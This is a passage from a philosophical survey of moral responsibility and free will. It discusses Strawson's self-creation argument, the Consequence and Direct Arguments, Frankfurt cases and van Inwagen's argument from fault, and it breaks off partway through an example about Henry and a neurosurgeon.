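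From examples like this, Hartman thinks, people jump to the conclusion that every unchosen trait undermines responsibility. Nagel made a jump of this sort openly. He started from familiar excuses, such as physical force and ignorance of the circumstances, and extended them to everything outside a person's control. The philosophical term for having traits that one did not choose or control is constitutive luck, and Hartman's objection is that there are very different kinds of it:

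- Some unchosen traits damage the ability to see and act on moral reasons. JoJo's upbringing did this to him, and abuse in childhood seems to have done it to the murderer Robert Harris.
- Most unchosen traits leave that ability alone. Hartman's examples include a liking for green curry and being drawn to certain kinds of partner.
- Some unchosen traits make responsibility possible. You could not see the case for giving to Oxfam, or act on it, without capacities that you never chose to have. You could not have chosen them freely, because you need them in order to choose freely.

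Your fondness for your friends is like the liking for curry. It helps explain why you bought the cake, but it did not prevent you from seeing the reasons for giving.

A sceptic can accept all these distinctions. Strawson can say that you have everyday responsibility and JoJo may not, and still hold that you are merely lucky to have the capacities that JoJo lacks. Hartman admits that explaining why the requirement is attractive does not show that it is false. Unchosen capacities might be necessary for responsibility in one way and rule it out in another, just as some philosophers think that libertarian responsibility both requires indeterminism and is ruled out by it. Hartman also admits that Strawson never explicitly generalises from damaging traits to all traits.

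JoJo's case may help the sceptic less than it first appears to. If he is excused because he did not choose his upbringing, then everybody is excused. But if he is excused because he cannot now see why torture is wrong, the excuse does not depend on how he became blind to this, and it does not cover people who can see it. David Shoemaker holds that only a person's present features reduce blame in such cases. If he is right, the example does not support the self-creation requirement.

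### Which are we surer of?

G. E. Moore replied to sceptics about the external world that he was more certain he was holding a pencil than of any premise in their arguments. On Hartman's account, Fischer and E. J. Coffman answer Strawson in the same way, saying it is more plausible that responsibility is possible than that it requires self-creation. The claim is modest because it does not imply that any actual person is responsible.

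In an interview with Richard Marshall, *deep control death and co*, Fischer says that he would rather reverse Strawson's argument and conclude that the requirement is too strict, because it leads to the absurd idea that we cause ourselves. He compares the sceptic's mistake to that of a child who keeps asking "why?" after getting a good answer. He admits that it is hard to explain exactly why this is a mistake, and that some people do not think it is one.

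The strength of this reply depends on where the confidence comes from. If it comes from the experience of choosing, as on the steps of the shop, it is weak evidence because, as Strawson points out, the experience persists even in people who accept his argument. If it comes from the way we blame, excuse and forgive one another, it may only be confidence that people are answerable for what they do. We also can't check for basic desert by looking, as Moore could with his pencil.

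Hurley has a reason for keeping responsibility that does not depend on how confident we are. When people discover they were badly wrong about something, they sometimes conclude that it does not exist and sometimes that they need a better account of it. They stopped believing in witches when they learned that nobody has magical powers, but they did not stop believing in the sun when they learned that it does not go round the earth.

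Which response is right depends partly on how words refer to things. Roughly, on what Hurley calls context-driven accounts, a word refers to whatever its users have been dealing with, even if they have false beliefs about it. On theory-driven accounts, it refers to whatever fits their theory, and to nothing if nothing fits. Context-driven accounts tend to make it harder to conclude that a thing doesn't exist. But Hurley argues that neither kind of account lets us conclude that nobody is responsible from the premise that responsibility has an impossible essence, because on both accounts an essence is supposed to explain something. A condition that nobody could meet doesn't explain why we excuse sleepwalkers and blame thieves, but responsiveness to reasons does, and Rigstad reports that Hurley thinks responsibility depends on it.

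Strawson could reply that he is asking whether anyone could have ultimate responsibility, not what explains why we excuse people. Hurley's argument works better against the claim that nobody is responsible in any sense, which Strawson does not make.

### Becoming responsible by degrees

Hartman thinks we become responsible gradually, even though we are not responsible for the character we start with. Suppose that when you were seven you gave half your pocket money to a school collection. You understood a little about why hunger is bad, and you could act on that understanding. On his view you were slightly responsible for giving the money, although you were not at all responsible for being the sort of child who would give it. Acts like this helped to form your character, so you became slightly responsible for that too. This made you more responsible for your later acts, and eventually you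 crossed a threshold and became fully responsible.

Hartman describes responsibility as emerging from conditions for which the person is not responsible. He thinks people ordinarily see responsibility this way, and his account preserves the idea that making ourselves has something to do with responsibility.

A little notation makes it clear where he and Strawson disagree. Let c₀ be the degree to which you are responsible for the character you start with, a₀ the degree to which you are responsible for your first act, c₁ the degree to which you are responsible for the character that this act helps to form, and so on. Both sides agree that c₀ = 0. According to the self-creation requirement, each a can be above zero only if the c before it is, and each later c can be above zero only if an earlier a is. So the chain runs:

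c₀ = 0 → a₀ = 0 → c₁ = 0 → a₁ = 0 → …

Responsibility stays at zero however long you live. On Hartman's view, a₀ is slightly above zero even though c₀ is zero, so the later values can grow.

So the emergence picture denies the requirement rather than meeting it. The gradualness of the process does not answer the regress, because the requirement rules out even a little responsibility at the start. But it does make the denial easier to believe, since few people think a seven-year-old deserves much praise or blame. It is also not strange for a property to arise from things that lack it, since living creatures consist of molecules that are not alive.

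It is harder to say why the child's grasp of reasons should be enough for her to deserve anything. Hartman (2022), in *Free Will and Moral Luck*, answers that she has the right sort of knowledge and control. He leaves open whether this control is responsiveness to reasons or agent causation. Strawson would say that heredity and upbringing gave her that control, so having it is still luck. Neil Levy has his own argument that luck removes responsibility, but Hartman quotes him as admitting that he can only point to clear cases and common intuitions to show what about luck removes it.

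The emergence picture also has an awkward consequence, which Taylor Cyr identified and Hartman accepts. Suppose a neuroscientist replaces the virtues of a gentle man, Vic, with vices while he sleeps, and in the morning Vic commits a murder entirely because of them. Vic is no more responsible for his new character than the seven-year-old was for hers, and he has more understanding and self-control than she had. So if she is responsible to some degree for her first free act, he seems to be responsible to some degree for the murder.

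Fischer and others try to avoid such results by adding a condition about how people came to have their values. If the condition is that people must first have had a chance to shape their values, it excuses the child as well as Vic, and nobody ever becomes responsible. If the condition is only that nobody has tampered with their values, it excuses only Vic. But then its defenders have to explain why tampering matters so much, given that neither Vic nor the child chose the values they acted on.

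### Does responsibility need a foundation?

In *Responsibility-Foundation*, Kershnar and Kelly argue that the lack of a starting point makes responsibility impossible even if Strawson's own argument fails. If anyone is responsible, they say, some minimal state or event must make a person responsible by itself. They call this a basic responsibility-maker and compare it with value. Money may be good because it buys medicine, and medicine because it restores health, but nothing in such a series is good unless something is good in itself.

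They consider two candidates, a person's whole psychology at a time and a decision. They argue that a psychology is not enough, because someone who came into existence a moment ago, like Frankenstein's monster, would not deserve blame for what he did next, whatever abilities he had. A decision is not enough either, because Alice would not be responsible for a decision to kill Smith if her brain generated it randomly or if it came from a psychology that someone had just implanted in her.

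They add that combining a psychology with a decision does not help, and neither does repeating the cycle. Even self-creation would not help. In their example, Chuck Norris travels back in time and becomes his own father, which would not make him responsible for anything.

The claim about combinations is the weakest. Kershnar and Kelly find it hard to see how combining two things for which a person is not responsible could make her responsible. But a marriage requires two people's consent, and neither person's is enough alone. Similarly, a decision that exercises the capacity to understand reasons may be enough for responsibility, even if neither the capacity nor a bare decision is. According to the emergence picture, a child becomes responsible in this way when she makes her first competent choice. Their view that nobody can be responsible for a decision that comes from an unchosen psychology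 is the self-creation requirement again.

Their example of the newly created person is better evidence, because it relies on your judgment about the case and not on the requirement. If it seems clear to you that he deserves no blame, even though he understands exactly what he is doing, you have some reason to doubt that anyone's first act could make them responsible. If he has the capacities that make ordinary people responsible, Hartman has to say that the newly created person deserves a little blame.

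Some critics think the demand for a prior source of responsibility must be mistaken, because a similar demand would make every kind of justification impossible. If you justify a belief by citing another belief, you can be asked to justify that one too. If only something already justified could justify a belief, and the chain could neither stop nor loop back, nobody would be justified in believing anything. Most philosophers reject the demand rather than accept that conclusion. They think some beliefs need no support from others, or that beliefs can support one another.

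Kershnar and Kelly reply that even if some beliefs justify themselves, no decision or state of mind can do the same for responsibility. Whether they are right depends on what one thinks of a first competent choice. But the comparison with belief shows that a regress is not enough to prove something impossible, because the rule that produces it may be false. Strawson accepts the rule about responsibility, so he needs a reason for it that has no counterpart for belief.

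A related thought is that an act cannot be to your credit or discredit if its ultimate explanation lies outside you. Philosophers disagree about whether Boris Kment's 2017 paper on free will and ultimate explanation supports the Basic Argument. Hartman lists it among works that endorse the argument or something like it, while Kershnar and Kelly list Kment among the argument's critics.

### Would creating yourself help?

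Griffin Klemick, in *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, asks what we would gain by meeting Strawson's requirement. To have chosen all your values, you would have to start with none, which would leave you no basis for choosing. You could not prefer charity to friendship, and if you happened to pick kindness, it would not be for a moral reason, so it is doubtful that you would deserve credit for it. Klemick quotes a similar point R. E. Hobart made in 1934, that if someone made his own original character and made a fine one, we could praise him for it only by crediting him with a still earlier character.

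Klemick then supposes that the self at least recognises moral reasons that hold for everyone. It still could not make some of life's most important choices. Morality does not dictate, for example, which career to follow. If the self decided to marry, it would have no particular affections to guide it and would have to calculate who would benefit most from its loyalty. Klemick thinks this is not a morally acceptable way to choose a spouse.

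He prefers a modest kind of self-creation, which he takes from Harry Frankfurt and Charles Taylor. We begin with desires we did not choose, and we make some of them our own by committing ourselves to them and acting on them. We also change what we value by trying to put it into words, which makes a vague sense of what matters more definite and sometimes different.

This is a plausible account of how people change, but Strawson said that deserving praise or blame would require creating oneself from nothing, not that doing so would be good. He could even take Klemick's argument as a further reason to think that ultimate responsibility is impossible, since neither a being without values nor one with unchosen values could deserve credit for anything.

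Klemick also suggests that dependence runs both ways, because his earlier actions had shaped the desires that influenced his choices. That may be true of most of what an adult cares about, but a baby's first desires did not come from anything the baby had done.

### From the act back to the character

Thomas Buchheim, writing in Philosophisches Jahrbuch (2021), tries to supply the argument that Strawson's critics say is missing for the requirement that we be responsible for how we are. He first asks why moral responsibility should involve self-creation, since people learn languages and turn themselves into good gymnasts without it. He answers that what you do results from how you are when you do it, and you cannot prevent this, so if you are responsible for the act, you must be responsible for how you are.

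Buchheim does not accept that nobody is responsible. He thinks Kant, Fichte and especially Schelling could avoid this conclusion because they held that people constitute themselves by a free act that is "intelligible", meaning roughly that it does not belong to the world of experience.

Buchheim says that the step from act to character follows logically, but it requires a transfer principle, a rule by which non-responsibility for one thing passes to whatever results from it. Hartman can agree that the seven-year-old gave her money because of how she was, and that she could not help acting from her character, and still hold that she was slightly responsible for giving it. To rule this out, a defender of the requirement has to show that non-responsibility passes from character to act in every case, even when the person understands the reasons and can act on them.

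## Deductive arguments from the ability to do otherwise

The Basic Argument needs a rule that takes us from people not being responsible for their characters to their not being responsible for their acts, and Strawson's critics say no one has justified such a rule. Incompatibilists who think determinism matters also use transfer principles, but they state them precisely and apply them to a stronger connection. Your fondness for your friends may only incline you to buy the cake, whereas if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature guarantee that you buy it.

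Widerker and Schnall, in *The Direct Argument for Incompatibilism*, set out the traditional argument, which has two premises:

1. If determinism is true, nobody could have avoided acting as they did.
2. People are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have avoided it.

So if determinism is true, nobody is morally responsible for what they do. Philosophers call the premise about responsibility the principle of alternative possibilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), compatibilists and incompatibilists both usually took it for granted until about fifty years ago. Compatibilists therefore had to show that you were able to give the money even though the past and the laws of nature settled that you would not.

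Van Inwagen thinks the words "could have" have caused needless confusion. "You could have ended my career", said to a friend who spoke carelessly at a press conference, means that it nearly happened. Said to an enemy who passed up a chance of revenge, it means that the enemy had the power to do it. The traditional argument is about power, so he prefers "was able to". If "could have" meant only that something else might have happened in exactly the same circumstances, determinism would rule it out by definition, but it would be much less obvious that responsibility requires it.

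### From the past and the laws to the act

Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument is the best-known defence of the claim that determinism removes alternatives. If determinism is true, what you do follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world in the remote past. You have no say over what happened before you were born or over what the laws are. So you have no say over what follows from them, including what you do now.

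In 1983 he made this exact with an operator, N. "Np" abbreviates "p, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the two rules that govern it. If □p means that p is logically necessary, and p → q means "if p, then q", the rules are:

- Alpha: from □p, infer Np.
- Beta: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

Alpha is hardly controversial, since nobody has a choice about logical truths. Beta is the transfer principle, and van Inwagen supported it with examples. Suppose nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes in 2000, and nobody has a choice about whether all life on earth ends that year if it does. Then nobody has a choice about whether all life on earth ends that year.

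Let H describe the complete state of the world at some time before there were any people, let L be all the laws of nature taken together, and let P be the truth that you buy the cake. The argument runs:

1. □((H & L) → P). This is what determinism implies.
2. □(H → (L → P)). This is the same claim rearranged.
3. N(H → (L → P)), from line 2 by Alpha.
4. NH. Nobody has a choice about the remote past.
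5. N(L → P), from lines 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL. Nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. NP, from lines 5 and 6 by Beta.

So nobody has, or ever had, a choice about whether you buy the cake. The same argument applies to any other truth, so if determinism is true, nobody has ever had a choice about anything.

The Consequence Argument avoids the fatalist's mistake of inferring that P is necessary merely because P follows necessarily from H and L, and H and L are true. If H and L were themselves necessary, P would be too. In the Consequence Argument, "nobody has a choice about it" counts as a kind of necessity that H and L really have, and Beta is the claim that this kind of necessity carries over in the same way.

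Some compatibilists replied early on that you are able to do anything you would do if you tried. Even in a deterministic world, you would have given the money if you had tried, but you would have failed if you had tried to change the laws. On this account of ability, the premises about the past and the laws are true and the conclusion is false, so Beta must be invalid. Incompatibilists answered that Beta is more plausible than any such account, and even many compatibilists had given up the simplest ones.

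### The untossed coin

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a problem with Beta that does not depend on any compatibilist theory. Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, explains it in two stages. First, Alpha and Beta together imply that if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about q, then nobody has a choice about whether p and q are both true. "If p, then if q, then p and q" is a logical truth, so by Alpha nobody has a choice about it, and applying Beta twice gives the result.

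The second stage is a counterexample to that result. Suppose nobody tosses a fair coin, though someone could have. Nobody can choose to make the coin land heads, so nobody has a choice about whether it fails to land heads. The same is true of tails. But someone did have a choice about whether it lands neither way, because they could have tossed it. So the result is false, and since Alpha seems valid, Beta is invalid.

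Van Inwagen accepted this. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) argues that the refutation is less secure than it looks, because it needs a particular reading of "no choice about" and the denial of a principle called conditional excluded middle. Applied to the coin, the principle implies that either it would have landed heads if someone had tossed it, or it would not have. If it would have, then anyone who could have tossed it could have done something that would have led to heads, and it is no longer clear that nobody had a choice about whether it landed heads. But many people find it odd that there should be a fact about how an untossed fair coin would have landed.

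Van Inwagen responded by changing the operator. He now calls a truth untouchable if nobody has ever been able to act in such a way that, if they had, it might have been false. The coin is then no longer a counterexample. If someone had tossed it, it might have landed heads and it might have landed tails, so neither the truth that it doesn't land heads nor the truth that it doesn't land tails is untouchable. Michael Huemer proposed an equivalent definition, on which a truth is untouchable if it would still hold no matter what anyone did.

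The new rule survives the counterexample but could still be invalid, and van Inwagen admits he is less confident of it than he once was of the old one. Hausmann argues that he should be more confident, because the new rule follows from standard principles about what would be true if something else were true. Suppose that p and "if p, then q" would both still be true whatever anyone did. Then if anyone performed any act they are able to perform, both would be true, and so q, which follows from them, would be true as well. Hence q is also untouchable.

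David Widerker suggested a different repair, which keeps the original operator but requires the conditional to be necessary, so that Nq follows from Np and □(p → q). The Consequence Argument then takes three lines: nobody has a choice about H and L taken together; necessarily, if H and L, then P; so nobody has a choice about P. But the first premise could be stronger than the separate claims that nobody has a choice about H and that nobody has a choice about L, as the coin example shows. One attraction of Hausmann's proof is that it closes this gap for the new operator.

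The repair makes the notion of ability somewhat artificial. Someone now counts as "able to falsify" a claim if they are able to do something such that, if they did it, the claim might be false. Hausmann points out that a barber called Bart, who is shaving himself, is then able to falsify the claim that 2 + 2 = 5, because he is able to shave, does so, and the claim is false. This doesn't undermine the argument, since H and L are truths. But Benjamin Schnieder has objected that much of the argument's force comes from premises that sound obvious in ordinary words, and we can't assume they stay obvious when the words are given a technical meaning. Hausmann leaves open whether the past and the laws are untouchable in the new sense.

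### Lewis on breaking the laws

David Lewis had already questioned this in 1981. He treated the Consequence Argument as an attempt to show that compatibilists must credit ordinary people with incredible powers. Suppose determinism is true and you bought the cake but were able to give the money instead. If you had given it, either the remote past or the laws would have been different, because together they entail that you didn't. According to the argument, you were therefore able to change the past or the laws, which is absurd.

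Lewis replied that this runs together two claims about what you were able to do:

- You were able to do something such that, if you had done it, the laws would have been different.
- You were able to do something that would have caused the laws to be different.

A compatibilist has to claim that you could have done something such that, if you had done it, there would have been a departure from the actual laws, but not that you could have caused that departure. Only the second claim is incredible. On Lewis's account of counterfactual conditionals, if you had given the money, the past would have been the same until shortly before your decision, when a very small departure from the actual laws would have let history take a different course. Your giving the money would not have caused that departure, which would have come first.

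Other philosophers keep the laws fixed when they consider what would have happened. In a deterministic world, they must say that if you had given the money, history would have been at least slightly different all the way back to the Big Bang. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that anyone with a theory of such conditionals must accept one result or the other for deterministic worlds, whatever they think about free will. Both results sound strange because we rarely ask what would have had to be different beforehand for someone to act differently.

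In the repaired argument, the laws are untouchable only if nobody has ever been able to do anything such that, if they had done it, the laws might have been different. Lewis denies that this condition is met, so the change that makes the rule valid also turns the premise about the laws into the point in dispute. The original premise, "nobody has a choice about the laws", sounds undeniable, but Lewis could accept it if having a choice means having causal power.

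Incompatibilists still have a good point, since it is natural to think that you can't do anything that would require the laws to be different, and not merely that you can't cause a law to change. If you can do only what fits with the actual past and the actual laws, it follows almost at once that no one can do otherwise if determinism is true. Compatibilists can answer that exercising any ability depends on things we don't control, and that the past seems fixed to us because causes come before their effects. *No Easy Compatibilism* describes the traditional choice as one between denying the fixity of the past and denying the fixity of the laws, and finds a theoretical drawback in each.

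One way to end the stalemate is to say that the two sides mean different things by "able". An Estonian speaker can speak Finnish in the sense that she could learn it quickly, but not in the sense that she could work as an interpreter. Similarly, perhaps you were able to give the money relative to the facts about you and the street, but not relative to all the facts about the past. Van Inwagen rejects this compromise. He thinks that he and Lewis both use "able" as people ordinarily do when making up their minds, and that one of them is wrong.

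### Frankfurt and the man who never intervenes

The dispute about Lewis would matter much less for responsibility if people could be responsible without having been able to do otherwise. Defenders of the principle that responsibility requires this ability can easily answer some apparent counterexamples. Martin Luther is supposed to have said "Here I stand. I can do no other", and we admire him for it. A man who becomes violent when he drinks may be unable to stop himself from hitting someone, yet still seem responsible. Defenders reply that Luther's earlier choices had shaped his conscience, and that the drinker could have stayed sober. They require only that the person was able to do otherwise at some point, either when acting or when forming the character or condition that led to the act.

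Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, presented a harder case. He thought the principle of alternative possibilities owes its appeal to examples of coercion, hypnosis and inner compulsion, in which the same thing that leaves a person no alternative also makes him act. Frankfurt separated these two effects, starting with threats. Jones has decided for his own reasons to do something when somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If he forgets his decision and acts from terror, he is not responsible for the act. Suppose instead that he acts only on his original decision, though the threat would have been enough to make him act. Then the threat seems to make no difference to his responsibility.

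An opponent can object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty, so Frankfurt changed the example. In the new version, Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide on something else, Black will make sure that he decides to do what Black wants and does it, by using a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. Readers can substitute any method they think would leave Jones without an alternative. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

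If you were in Jones's place, with Black determined that you should buy the cake, you might still buy it because you wanted to please your friends. You would then seem exactly as responsible as if Black had stayed at home, even though you could not have done anything else. According to Frankfurt, this is because Black's presence played no part in your act, and a fact that doesn't help to explain why you did something can't excuse you for doing it. He proposed replacing the old principle with a weaker one, on which you are not responsible if you did something *only* because you could not have done otherwise.

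Frankfurt considered the principle that you are not responsible if you acted because you could not have done otherwise, and saw that incompatibilists could use it as easily as the original. If the past and the laws of nature determined your act and left no alternative, then you acted because of something that left no alternative. Frankfurt's weaker principle excuses you if you acted *only* because you could not have done otherwise, so you may still be responsible if you also acted because you really wanted to. He says that this principle does not appear to conflict with compatibilism, but he defends it more by appeal to how we understand excuses than by argument.

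Some critics deny that Black removes Jones's ability to do otherwise. Kadri Vihvelin argues that having the power to take away an ability is different from taking it away. Black puts Jones at constant risk of losing the ability, but Jones keeps it as long as Black does nothing. A related reply relies on general abilities, such as the ability to drive, which a healthy driver keeps even when stranded miles from any car. Jones certainly keeps his general abilities, but they may not be enough for the traditional principle, since incompatibilists wanted an ability that people could have used in their actual circumstances.

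Others grant that Jones could not have decided otherwise but argue that he could at least have failed to do the deed *on his own*, in which case Black would have stepped in. Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and objects that they are not robust enough to matter. If Black had stepped in, Jones would have been a puppet, and it is hard to see how the possibility of becoming a puppet could make him responsible. Defenders of flickers reply that an alternative might still matter as a sign that nothing determined what he did.

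### How does Black know?

The most influential objection concerns how Black could know what Jones will decide before Jones decides it. Frankfurt suggested in a footnote that Black might rely on a sign, such as a twitch that always appears on Jones's face when he is about to choose one option and never when he is about to choose the other. Robert Kane, Widerker and Carl Ginet argued that this leads to a dilemma. If the sign guarantees the decision, then something earlier has determined what Jones decides, and an incompatibilist has no reason to agree that he is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, then Jones could still have decided differently after giving the sign, so he had a real alternative. Either way, the case doesn't show a responsible person with no alternatives.

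Fischer accepts a sign that guarantees Jones's decision, and he doesn't insist that Jones is responsible. He argues that if Jones is not responsible, Black can't be the reason, since Black's device never affects him. So the mere absence of alternatives does not remove responsibility. This is a good argument against one explanation of why determinism would matter, but in making it Fischer gives up the simple counterexample that made Frankfurt's paper famous.

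Pereboom offers a case in which determinism is false. Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction. Only a strong moral reason could change his mind, and even that might not. Whether such a reason will occur to him is not determined. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would make him choose to cheat if it detected that the reason had occurred to him. The reason never occurs to him, and he cheats on his own. Because it could have occurred to him at any moment, its absence up to any given moment did not guarantee that he would cheat. Yet he could not have decided against cheating without first thinking of the reason, which would have set off the device.

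Joe does seem blameworthy. A critic will ask whether it was up to him to think harder about the people he was cheating. If it was, he had an alternative that seems more important than a flicker, although thinking of a moral reason is not the same as deciding to act on it. If it wasn't up to him, it is less clear that he deserves blame for failing to think of that reason.

A third kind of answer does without the sign. David Hunt imagines that Jones's deliberation is normal and undetermined, but that something has blocked every path in his brain except the one he happens to take. Alfred Mele and David Robb imagine a process, already running in Jones's brain, that will produce the decision at a certain moment unless he makes it himself at that moment, which he does. The objection to both cases is that if the state of Jones's brain leaves only one possible decision, it is hard to say how this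 differs from determining the decision.

None of these answers has persuaded most incompatibilists, and more than fifty years of increasingly elaborate cases have produced little agreement. But even a perfect Frankfurt case would not show that responsibility is compatible with determinism. Black does nothing, whereas in a deterministic world the past and the laws lead to your purchase through your own deliberation. Fischer made this point in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) by explaining how someone could accept Frankfurt's claim about alternatives and remain an incompatibilist. Compatibilists still need an account of responsibility that is compatible with determinism, and Fischer later gave one based on the control people exercise in what they actually do.

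### The Direct Argument

Van Inwagen also has an argument that leaves out the ability to do otherwise, so Frankfurt cases do not obviously affect it. He replaces N with an operator about responsibility, which later writers call NR. "NR(p)" means that p is true and that nobody bears, or has ever borne, any share of the moral responsibility for it. The two rules become:

- Rule A: from □p, infer NR(p).
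- Rule B: from NR(p) and NR(p → q), infer NR(q).

The derivation has the same seven lines as before. Nobody is even partly responsible for the state of the world before there were people, or for the laws of nature. If determinism is true, that state and the laws together entail that you buy the cake. So nobody, including you, is even partly responsible for your buying it.

Van Inwagen's main example of Rule B is a snakebite. Nobody is responsible for the fact that a cobra bites John on his thirtieth birthday, or for the fact that if it does, he dies that day. So nobody is responsible for the fact that he dies that day. Widerker and Schnall show the example's intuitive appeal by imagining Alice, who insists that someone is responsible for the death. She denies that anyone set the snake on John, or that anyone could have saved him but chose not to. It is hard to see what she could mean.

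Van Inwagen did not think he could prove Rule B, and he challenged compatibilists to find a counterexample that doesn't presuppose compatibilism. Ravizza (1994), in *Semi-Compatibilism and the Transfer of Non-Responsibility*, responded with cases modelled on Frankfurt's. In one, Betty, a double agent, sets off explosives on a mountain at T1, and the avalanche crushes an enemy base at T3. Her commanders doubt her loyalty and have hidden Ralph below her with explosives of his own. If she had not acted, he would have set them off at T2, and the base would still have fallen at T3. Betty is not responsible for Ralph being there, or for the fact that if he is there, the base falls at T3. But she is surely responsible, at least in part, for its fall.

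This is not quite a counterexample, because Rule B requires that *nobody* be responsible for the starting facts, and Betty's commanders are responsible for sending Ralph. Ravizza therefore replaces Ralph with a natural cause. The glacier is melting and shifting, and if Betty had not set off her explosives, ice and rock would have broken loose and crushed the base at T3 anyway. Nobody is responsible for the erosion or for the fact that it would have crushed the base, but Betty is still partly responsible for the base being crushed.

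A defender of the rule might object that the erosion never destroyed anything. Stump and Fischer describe another of Ravizza's cases, in which a goat kicks a boulder and starts an avalanche that would be enough by itself to destroy the camp. Here two actual causes operate at the same time. Nobody is responsible for the goat's kick or for the fact that it is enough to destroy the camp, yet Betty is again partly responsible for the destruction.

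Ted Warfield responded by tightening the rule as Widerker had tightened Beta. On his version, non-responsibility passes from p to q only if it is strictly necessary that if p, then q. The goat's kick does not meet this condition, because the boulder could have stuck on a ledge. If determinism is true, the past and the laws together do meet it. So the new rule avoids the goat counterexample and still yields the conclusion about the cake.

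Ravizza's cases also contain two routes to the same result, and Betty is responsible because of the route that runs through her. In a deterministic world there is only one route, which runs from the past and the laws through your decision to the result. An incompatibilist can therefore accept what Ravizza says about Betty and still insist that non-responsibility passes along the route that actually leads to the result.

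Michael McKenna objects to this route because, in van Inwagen's examples, the chain from the starting facts to the result never passes through a normal person who deliberates and decides. A compatibilist will say that responsibility can begin with such a person, as Hartman says it can with the child's first competent choice. If so, we can't infer from the snakebite example whether someone is responsible for their choice about the cake.

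Widerker and Schnall reply with a case that includes a normal deliberator. A soldier, Jones, phones in sick. Later his commanding officer sees a man on the beach who looks exactly like Jones, and after some thought decides to reprimand Jones the next day. The officer is not to blame for believing that he saw Jones, or for the fact that this belief led to a reprimand. So he is not to blame for the reprimand. They also argue that a rule of inference is either valid everywhere or not valid at all. Critics who want to exempt normal choices need a reason other than the wish to save compatibilism.

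Yael Loewenstein points out that the officer has the familiar excuse that he didn't know any better. Compatibilists already accept this excuse and don't need Rule B to explain it. Beck, in *The Direct Argument Is a Prima Facie Threat to Compatibilism*, answers that this explains why the officer is blameless, but not why his blamelessness *follows* from the two premises. The way light scatters explains why the sky is blue, but "the sky is blue and grass is green, so the sky is blue" is still a valid inference.

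Beck also tests whether the inference about the officer looks valid because of a narrower rule about blameless ignorance. Bob murders Carol with a machine that kills by gamma radiation, a concept he lacks. He is blamelessly ignorant that the machine exposes her to gamma radiation, and that if it does, she dies. But he knows that her death is wrong. So blameless ignorance does not pass from premises to conclusion, and the narrower rule can't explain why the inference looks valid.

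Beck concludes only that the Direct Argument is a threat compatibilists must answer, and this seems right. The officer is a normal person, but he is unlike the people compatibilists most want to hold responsible, who know what they are doing and that it is wrong. A neutral example involving such people is hard to find. Both sides may refuse to call the person blameless if the example leaves open whether the choice was determined, and compatibilists will reject that verdict if the choice is determined in the example. The support for Rule B therefore comes from cases that differ from the disputed one, and how far the rule extends depends on whether one thinks an informed choice can be a new source of responsibility.

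It is also doubtful whether the argument avoids the subject of ability. Widerker asked why we are sure that nobody is responsible for the laws of nature, if not because nobody could have prevented them from holding. McKenna and Ishtiyaque Haji offered other reasons, for example that no human being brought the laws about. Widerker and Schnall test these reasons with a miracle worker called Smith, who did not bring any law about but can suspend one on a particular occasion. He could prevent a tragedy this way but, for bad reasons, does not. Smith is to blame, so not having made the laws is not enough to clear us of responsibility for them. The reason we are not responsible for them seems to be that we lack Smith's power.

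The Direct Argument is still in a different position from the repaired Consequence Argument. Lewis says only that if you had given the money, the laws would have been slightly different. He doesn't say that you can suspend them, as Smith can, and few people would call you responsible for the laws just because they would have been different. So a follower of Lewis who rejects the claim that the laws are untouchable still has to accept that nobody is responsible for them. Whether the Direct Argument succeeds against such a compatibilist therefore depends on Rule B.

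### Fault, advice and the starving cat

Van Inwagen's 2025 paper offers yet another route, which starts from what it is for something to be a person's fault. He thinks that we mostly blame people for states of affairs. If Henry promised to feed van Inwagen's cat during a holiday and the cat starved, van Inwagen would be unlikely to say that it was Henry's fault that he didn't feed it. He would say that it was Henry's fault that the cat is dead. The argument goes like this:

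1. If the cat's death is Henry's fault, there is something that Henry did not do and should have done. Suppose it is feeding the cat.
2. If he should have fed the cat, then "You should feed the cat" would have been the right answer if he had asked whether to feed it or to do something else.
3. That is the right answer only if Henry was able to feed the cat.
4. So if the cat's death is Henry's fault, he was able to do something that he did not do.

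The argument depends mainly on the link between advice and ability. Van Inwagen illustrates it with someone who asks where to take a friend to dinner that night and is told to take her to a famous restaurant in France. When he protests that he has only a couple of hundred dollars in the bank, the adviser replies that he knows it's impossible but that it is still his advice. Van Inwagen thinks moral advice to do the impossible is just as absurd.

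Van Inwagen's argument resembles an older one from the principle that "ought" implies "can". If Kristin is to blame for robbing a bank, she ought not to have robbed it, and if she ought not to have, she was able to refrain. Critics of the older argument have pointed out that it covers only blame. People who do something admirable have done what they should, so the principle doesn't show whether they could have done otherwise. Van Inwagen's argument has the same limit, since nobody calls a rescue the rescuer's fault.

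He claims that his argument does not depend on the principle of alternative possibilities, which he thinks is doubtful even without Frankfurt's argument against it. Suppose an ambulance driver hears the address 778 Dowling Street, repeats it, and speeds to 78 Downing Street, and the patient dies. The driver has taken so much methamphetamine that he could not have remembered an unfamiliar address for more than two minutes. He is responsible for going to the wrong place, though by then he could not go to the right one. The principle about fault fits this case easily, because it requires only that there was something the driver should have done at some time, such as leaving the drug alone.

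Van Inwagen uses two stories to test whether Frankfurt's method undermines the new argument. In the first, the President has invited Henry to Camp David for a week. Henry asks the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an advice column, what he should do. Appiah rightly tells him to stay at home and feed the cat, but Henry goes anyway. The second story adds Nellie the Nefarious Neurosurgeon, who wants Henry to go. If he decides not to, she will manipulate his brain so that he reverses the decision. Henry never wavers, so she does not intervene.

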